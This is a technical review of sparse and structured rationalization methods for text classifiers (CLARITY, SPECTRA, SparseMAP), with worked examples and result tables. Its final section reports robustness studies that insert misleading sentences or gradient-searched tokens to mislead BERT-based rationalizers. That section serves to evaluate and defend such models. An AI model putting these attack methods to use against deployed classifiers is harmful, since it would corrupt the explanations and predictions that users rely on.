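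To make joint training easier, Dai and Goebel let a small rationalizer learn from the selections and predictions of a larger one. For the smallest BERT model, the standard deviation of the selected share over ten seeds fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percentage points. An experiment with images suggests that the small model benefits mainly from the selections. Its accuracy was 0.889 without a teacher, 0.967 when it learned only the teacher's selections, and 0.702 when it learned only the predictions. This is consistent with the view that finding the right words or parts of an image is harder than predicting from them.

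### Constraints and penalties in CLARITY

*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes CLARITY, a classifier with a "sparse-attention-based rationale extractor" that selects concise, coherent spans. CLARITY maps the selected words to values that represent learned concepts, then predicts the label from those values.

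The extractor multiplies the size of each hidden state by the size of its gradient and divides by the largest result in the text. It uses this score to rescale the hidden state, which it then passes through a learned linear layer. A word is in the rationale if its output is above zero. The exact zeros therefore come from this threshold, not from sparsemax or any other map onto the simplex, and the threshold can select any number of words.

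Bailleux and colleagues state two strict conditions for the mask. Any word between two selected words must also be selected, which allows only one span, and the share of selected words must not exceed a limit τ. CLARITY's training procedure does not enforce either condition. It only encourages short, unbroken rationales by adding two penalties to the loss, one for changes between neighbouring mask values, as in the model from 2016, and one for deviating from the target length.

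In their own measurements, trained models do not meet the first condition. On SST-2, a set of film review sentences, the rationales average about 16 tokens, while unbroken spans in the sentiment datasets average 3.1 to 3.4 tokens. A typical rationale therefore consists of about five separate pieces. Their extractor does score better than ordinary attention on contiguity, with an average span of 3.8 tokens against 2.3, but its rationales are still far from being single spans.

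The length of 16 tokens is also hard to reconcile with the limit of τ = 0.2 that Bailleux and colleagues recommend for most datasets. SST sentences average 17 words, according to Jain and colleagues, so 16 tokens would be almost half of an average sentence even if the tokenizer split every word in two.

The implementation details list "contiguous spans" with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 25 tokens, but don't explain how the model applies these settings. A minimum of 5 tokens per span would contradict the measured average span length of 3.1 to 3.4. The settings could instead be hard limits on the length of the whole rationale, but such limits would not make it contiguous.

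CLARITY also applies its mask to hidden states and averages those at the selected positions. As in the averaging design with sparsemax, an unselected word can still affect the prediction through its neighbours' hidden states. An optional connection passes the encoder's summary of the whole text directly to the classifier, so even an empty mask would not hide the text from it.

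## Building the limits into the selection layer

CLARITY only penalises long or broken rationales, so a trained model can still produce them. Guerreiro and Martins instead build the limits into the layer that turns scores into a mask. Their method, SPECTRA (sparse structured text rationalization), keeps the selector and predictor of the masking design and replaces only sparsemax. In place of attention weights, the new layer returns the mask z that maximises:

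(s_1·z_1 + … + s_n·z_n) + r·(z_1·z_2 + … + z_(n−1)·z_n) − ½·(z_1² + … + z_n²)

where every z_i lies between 0 and 1 and z_1 + … + z_n is at most B.

The first part adds up the scores of the selected words. The second adds a bonus r for each pair of neighbouring words that are both selected. B is the budget in words, which the user sets as a share of the text, for example 20 percent. As in sparsemax, the squared term makes the output change gradually with the scores.

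The values no longer have to sum to 1, so a fully selected word reaches the predictor at full strength, however many others are selected. The budget sets only a maximum length. Ignoring the bonus, a word with a negative score never enters the rationale, so a text with few positive scores gets a short one. If all the scores are negative, the rationale is empty, which cannot happen with sparsemax.

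### Finding the best selection

Suppose for now that each word is either selected or not. A 280-word review with a limit of 56 selected words has more than 10^59 possible selections, but a dynamic programme finds the best one without listing them. It goes through the text from left to right and stores the best total so far for each number of words selected. It keeps separate totals for selections that include the current word and those that skip it, because the bonus for the next word depends on this.

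For example, the four words of the review "Fun but not good" might score 1.0, 0, 0.8 and 0.6, with a bonus of 0.5 and a budget of two words.

| Word read | None used | One used, current word skipped | One used, current word kept | Two used, current word skipped | Two used, current word kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fun" | 0 | – | 1.0 | – | – |
| "but" | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | – | 1.5 |
| "not" | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
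| "good" | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Each entry is computed from at most two earlier ones. For the last entry, the programme can add "good" to "fun", which gives 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, or to "not", which gives 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.9, including the bonus of 0.5. The best selection is "not good". Without the bonus, the best selection would be "fun" and "not", with a total of 1.8.

The number of entries is proportional to the text length times the budget. Since the budget is a share of the text, doubling the length quadruples the work. In Guerreiro and Martins's experiments, one pass over the SST training data took 20 seconds with SPECTRA and 15 with sparsemax. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one pass took 600 seconds with SPECTRA and 120 with sparsemax.

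### Mixing selections so that the model can learn

A single best selection cannot train the selector because, as with truncation, its derivative with respect to the scores is zero. SPECTRA therefore uses SparseMAP, which *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020) describes as a middle ground between taking the highest-scoring structure and averaging over all of them.

SparseMAP gives each complete selection a share. The shares sum to 1, and most are exactly zero. A word's mask value is the total share of the selections that contain it. The shares maximise the average score of the selections, weighted by share, minus half the sum of squared mask values. The bonus for two neighbouring words is r times the total share of the selections that contain both. That total can differ from the product of the two words' mask values. If every permitted selection contains exactly one word, SparseMAP is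 the same as sparsemax.

The algorithm calls the dynamic programme several times. Guerreiro and Martins trained with temperatures of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. At 0.2, the scores in the example become 5, 0, 4 and 3, and the bonus becomes 2.5. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The dynamic programme finds the best selection, "not good", with a total of 9.5.
2. The algorithm subtracts each word's current mask value from its score, which leaves 5, 0, 3 and 2. The best selection is now "fun" and "not", with 8, against 7.5 for "not good".
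3. It adds this selection to the mixture and finds the best shares, 0.75 for "not good" and 0.25 for "fun" and "not". The mask is (0.25, 0, 1, 0.75).
4. It subtracts the new mask values from the scores. Both selections now total 7.75 and no other does better, so the algorithm stops.

This mask has a useful gradient. Raising the original score of "fun" by 0.01 raises its mask value from 0.25 to 0.275 and lowers that of "good" from 0.75 to 0.725. Small changes to the other two scores don't change the mask, because both selections contain "not" and neither contains "but".

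LP-SparseMAP extends SparseMAP to problems where several constraints overlap and no fast algorithm finds the best overall structure. It solves a small SparseMAP problem for each constraint, averages the answers for shared variables, and repeats with corrections until the answers agree. SPECTRA needs this when it links words across two sentences, because each word has its own limit on links. For ordinary rationales, Guerreiro and Martins combine the bonus and the budget in one constraint, so LP-SparseMAP reduces to plain SparseMAP.

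### What the budget limits

The budget limits the sum of the mask values, not the number of selected words. Suppose the mixture puts half its weight on selecting the first two words of a text and half on selecting the next two. Each selection respects a budget of two, and the mask values, 0.5 for each of the four words, sum to 2. But all four values are nonzero, so the predictor receives information from all four words.

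The review "Fun but not good" shows how this depends on the temperature.

| Temperature | Mask | Sum of values | Words with nonzero values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.65, 0.55 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.25, 0, 1, 0.75 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

*Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) measures the same effect in a layer that uses SparseMAP to retrieve k stored images of handwritten digits in response to a new image. At the higher temperature tested, the layer returned exactly k images in 87.3 percent of cases for k = 2, 80 percent for k = 4 and 60 percent for k = 8. In the other cases, it mixed more than k images. At a temperature ten times lower, the figures were 99.9, 99.3 and 95 percent.

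For validation and testing, Guerreiro and Martins lower the temperature to 0.001. At that temperature, the layer mixes two selections of the same size only if the gap between their total scores is less than 0.001 per word in which they differ. The final rationale should therefore respect the budget except when selections are almost tied. Because the selector is trained at the higher temperature, it also can't undo the lower one by shrinking its scores, as it could if the temperature were fixed throughout training.

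*SPECTRA* does not confirm this with a count. Guerreiro and Martins define rationale length as the share of words not zeroed out and report it for sparsemax, fusedmax and HardKuma, but not for SPECTRA. *CREST* (2023), which combines SPECTRA with a generator of altered texts, claims that the budget keeps the rationale within the set number of tokens. This is true when the layer returns a single selection, but a mixture of selections can exceed that number.

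Training at the test temperature would make the lengths exact from the start but remove most of the gradient. When the layer returns a single selection, as it does in the example at 0.05, small changes to the scores don't change the mask. The higher training temperature avoids this but creates a mismatch, because the predictor is trained on partly masked words and tested on words that are almost always fully in or out. One benefit of the mismatch is that when the test-time weights are all 0 or 1, the selector can't pass information to the predictor through their size, though it still can through its choice of words.

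#### Constrained sparsemax

Constrained sparsemax, which Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins proposed for machine translation in 2018, caps each weight separately. It returns the nearest point of the simplex at which no weight exceeds its cap u_i:

a_i = min(max(s_i − τ, 0), u_i)

In translation, the caps keep the model from putting too much attention on one source word. They do not help shorten a rationale, because a lower cap forces the weight onto more words. For the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, plain sparsemax gives (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0). A cap of 0.5 on every word gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and a cap of 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0). If no weight can exceed 1/k, at least k words must have nonzero weight, so the cap sets a minimum length.

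The function is closely related to SPECTRA's layer. Multiplying weights capped at 1/k by k gives values between 0 and 1 that sum to k. As Santos and colleagues note, these are exactly the masks that SparseMAP can produce when every selection has k words. Until the temperature is lowered, a SparseMAP layer with this constraint therefore also selects at least k words. A budget of "at most B" allows shorter rationales, but under either constraint only a low temperature enforces a maximum length.

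### How far the bonus encourages contiguity

The bonus favors adjacent words but does not require them. In the example, "not good" beats "fun" and "not" only if the bonus exceeds 0.4, the difference between the scores of "fun" and "good". Guerreiro and Martins used bonuses of 0.001 and 0.005. With the larger one, "good" would have to score within 0.005 of "fun" to be chosen. The effect of such a small bonus depends on the scale of the scores, which the selector learns. As with fusedmax, larger gaps weaken the effect.

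Guerreiro and Martins observe that SPECTRA's rationales for beer reviews usually skip common function words, which leaves gaps within phrases. The dynamic programme could enforce a single span if it also recorded whether a span had already ended, but SPECTRA does not do this.

Santos and colleagues give the most direct evidence that the bonus helps. They adapted SPECTRA so that the layer selects exactly k words and the predictor receives one weighted sum of their vectors instead of a masked text. They trained it with and without a bonus of 0.001, using five seeds for each. On the beer reviews, the F1 score for overlap with human rationales averaged 0.63 with the bonus and 0.42 without it. Part of this difference may come from the choice of seeds, because the scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 with the bonus and from 0.29 to 0.62 without it. The squared error of the predicted ratings was slightly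 higher with the bonus, at 0.020 compared with 0.017.

### Accuracy compared with other methods

Guerreiro and Martins compared SPECTRA with the other methods over five seeds per dataset. The table shows average F1 scores, except for the beer reviews, where it shows squared error (lower is better).

| Method | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Beer reviews (error) | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.019 | 0.87 |
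| Sparsemax | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.019 | 0.89 |
| Fusedmax | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.018 | 0.85 |
| HardKuma | 0.80 | – | – | 0.019 | 0.90 |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.91 |

Two of HardKuma's averages are missing because the ones Guerreiro and Martins printed fall outside the range of the five seeds. They give an average of 0.90 for AgNews, where the seeds range from 0.87 to 0.88, and 0.87 for IMDB, where the range is 0.90 to 0.91. The two averages were probably swapped.

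SPECTRA and sparsemax predict about equally well. Sparsemax is ahead by two points on SST, and SPECTRA is ahead by two on the hotel reviews, where the test set has only 200 texts, so the difference is about four reviews. The comparison also does not control for rationale length. On IMDB, sparsemax selected about 2 percent of the text, while SPECTRA had a budget of 20 percent.

Guerreiro and Martins also trained SPECTRA with different budgets, using one seed for each.

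| Dataset | Budget of 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.578 | 0.726 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.803 |
| AgNews | 0.870 | 0.903 | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.918 |
| IMDB | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Beer reviews (error) | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.895 |

The budget matters most for short texts. SST sentences average fewer than 20 words, so a 5 percent budget allows about one word and 10 percent about two. The second word raises F1 by seven points, but doubling the budget again hardly helps. On IMDB, a rationale of five or six words supports the prediction as well as one of 56. For long reviews, users therefore can't rely much on accuracy to choose the length and have to base it on what readers need.

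### Agreement with human rationales

SPECTRA and sparsemax differ most clearly in how well their selections match the words that people marked. The table shows the average F1 score for this overlap, with the range over five seeds in brackets. The last two methods sample their masks during training and then keep the best span of the set length.

| Method | Beer reviews | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
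| SPECTRA | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |
| Sparsemax | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
| HardKuma | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| Yes-or-no sampling, best span | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) | 0.14 (0.12–0.15) |
| Softmax with added noise, best span | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) | 0.36 (0.29–0.48) |

SPECTRA's worst seed on the beer reviews matched the human marks slightly better than the best sparsemax seed. Length cannot explain this gap, because sparsemax selected 11 percent of the text on average and SPECTRA's budget was 10 percent. The highest possible score is also similar for both. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that human marks cover 18.3 percent of the text in its version of the beer data. Even if every selected word is marked, a method that selects 10 percent of the text can score at most about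 0.71, and one that selects 11 percent can reach about 0.75.

On the hotel reviews, length probably does matter, because sparsemax selected only 3 percent of the text. HardKuma selected 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that people had marked, and had the highest overlap. Its scores on the beer reviews were far less stable, with one seed scoring 0.90 and another 0.00, the score of an empty rationale.

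The human annotations cover whole sentences, which favors SPECTRA over sparsemax. Contiguity alone does not ensure high overlap, though, since the method that samples yes-or-no choices always returned a single span and still scored below sparsemax on both datasets. The overlap scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Tests with inserted text

Later studies tested whether SPECTRA ignores irrelevant text added to the input. If the selector leaves out an added sentence, it cannot reach the predictor. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with a version of SPECTRA that uses BERT for both the selector and the predictor. They describe the budget but not the neighbour bonus. They inserted misleading sentences at the start or end of a text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review, and compared SPECTRA with a BERT model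 that reads the full text.

Besides the reviews, the experiments used MultiRC, FEVER (checking a claim against a passage) and SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage). On these three datasets, the models selected whole sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent, or F1 for SQuAD.

| Dataset | Full text, original | Full text, with inserted sentence | SPECTRA, original | SPECTRA, with inserted sentence |
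|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 93.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 | 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.5 | 51.3 |
| FEVER | 90.7 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 45.5 |

Under attack, SPECTRA loses less performance than the full-text model on four of the five datasets, a result Chen and colleagues emphasise. On FEVER and SQuAD, however, SPECTRA starts so far behind that the full-text model still does better after the attack. The clear success is on the beer reviews, where SPECTRA keeps almost all its accuracy and the full-text model loses more than 34 points.

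On the hotel reviews, SPECTRA falls to 51.3 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The task was to judge cleanliness, and the inserted sentences used adjectives such as "filthy". Chen and colleagues examined the problem in VIB, another rationalizer that did badly on these reviews. When the inserted sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5 percent of the time. When the adjective was "old" or "new", VIB selected it half the time. A short rationale may make such an error more harmful, because the predictor has few other words to outweigh the wrong one.

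This failure hardly affected agreement with the human marks. On the hotel reviews, SPECTRA's accuracy fell by 43 points, but its overlap score fell only from 19.5 to 18.3 percent. On average, the model selected 31.6 percent of the inserted words, which was enough to mislead the predictor without displacing many of the marked words.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the opposite failure, in which the rationale changes and the prediction does not. They inserted five groups of five tokens into each text and used the model's gradients to search for tokens that would disturb the selection. They too used SPECTRA with a budget and no bonus. On the beer reviews, accuracy went from 91.67 to 91.13 percent, but overlap with the human marks fell from 38.56 to 26.94. The new rationale included about half of the inserted tokens and only 58 percent of the words selected before.

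The budget makes the damage worse. Once a rationale reaches its limit, each meaningless token selected displaces a word from the review, except for the few extra places that the longer text allows. The search for these tokens needed full access to the model, so a person writing an ordinary review would not find them by chance. Zhang and colleagues also found that tokens chosen for one model disturbed others, though less strongly.
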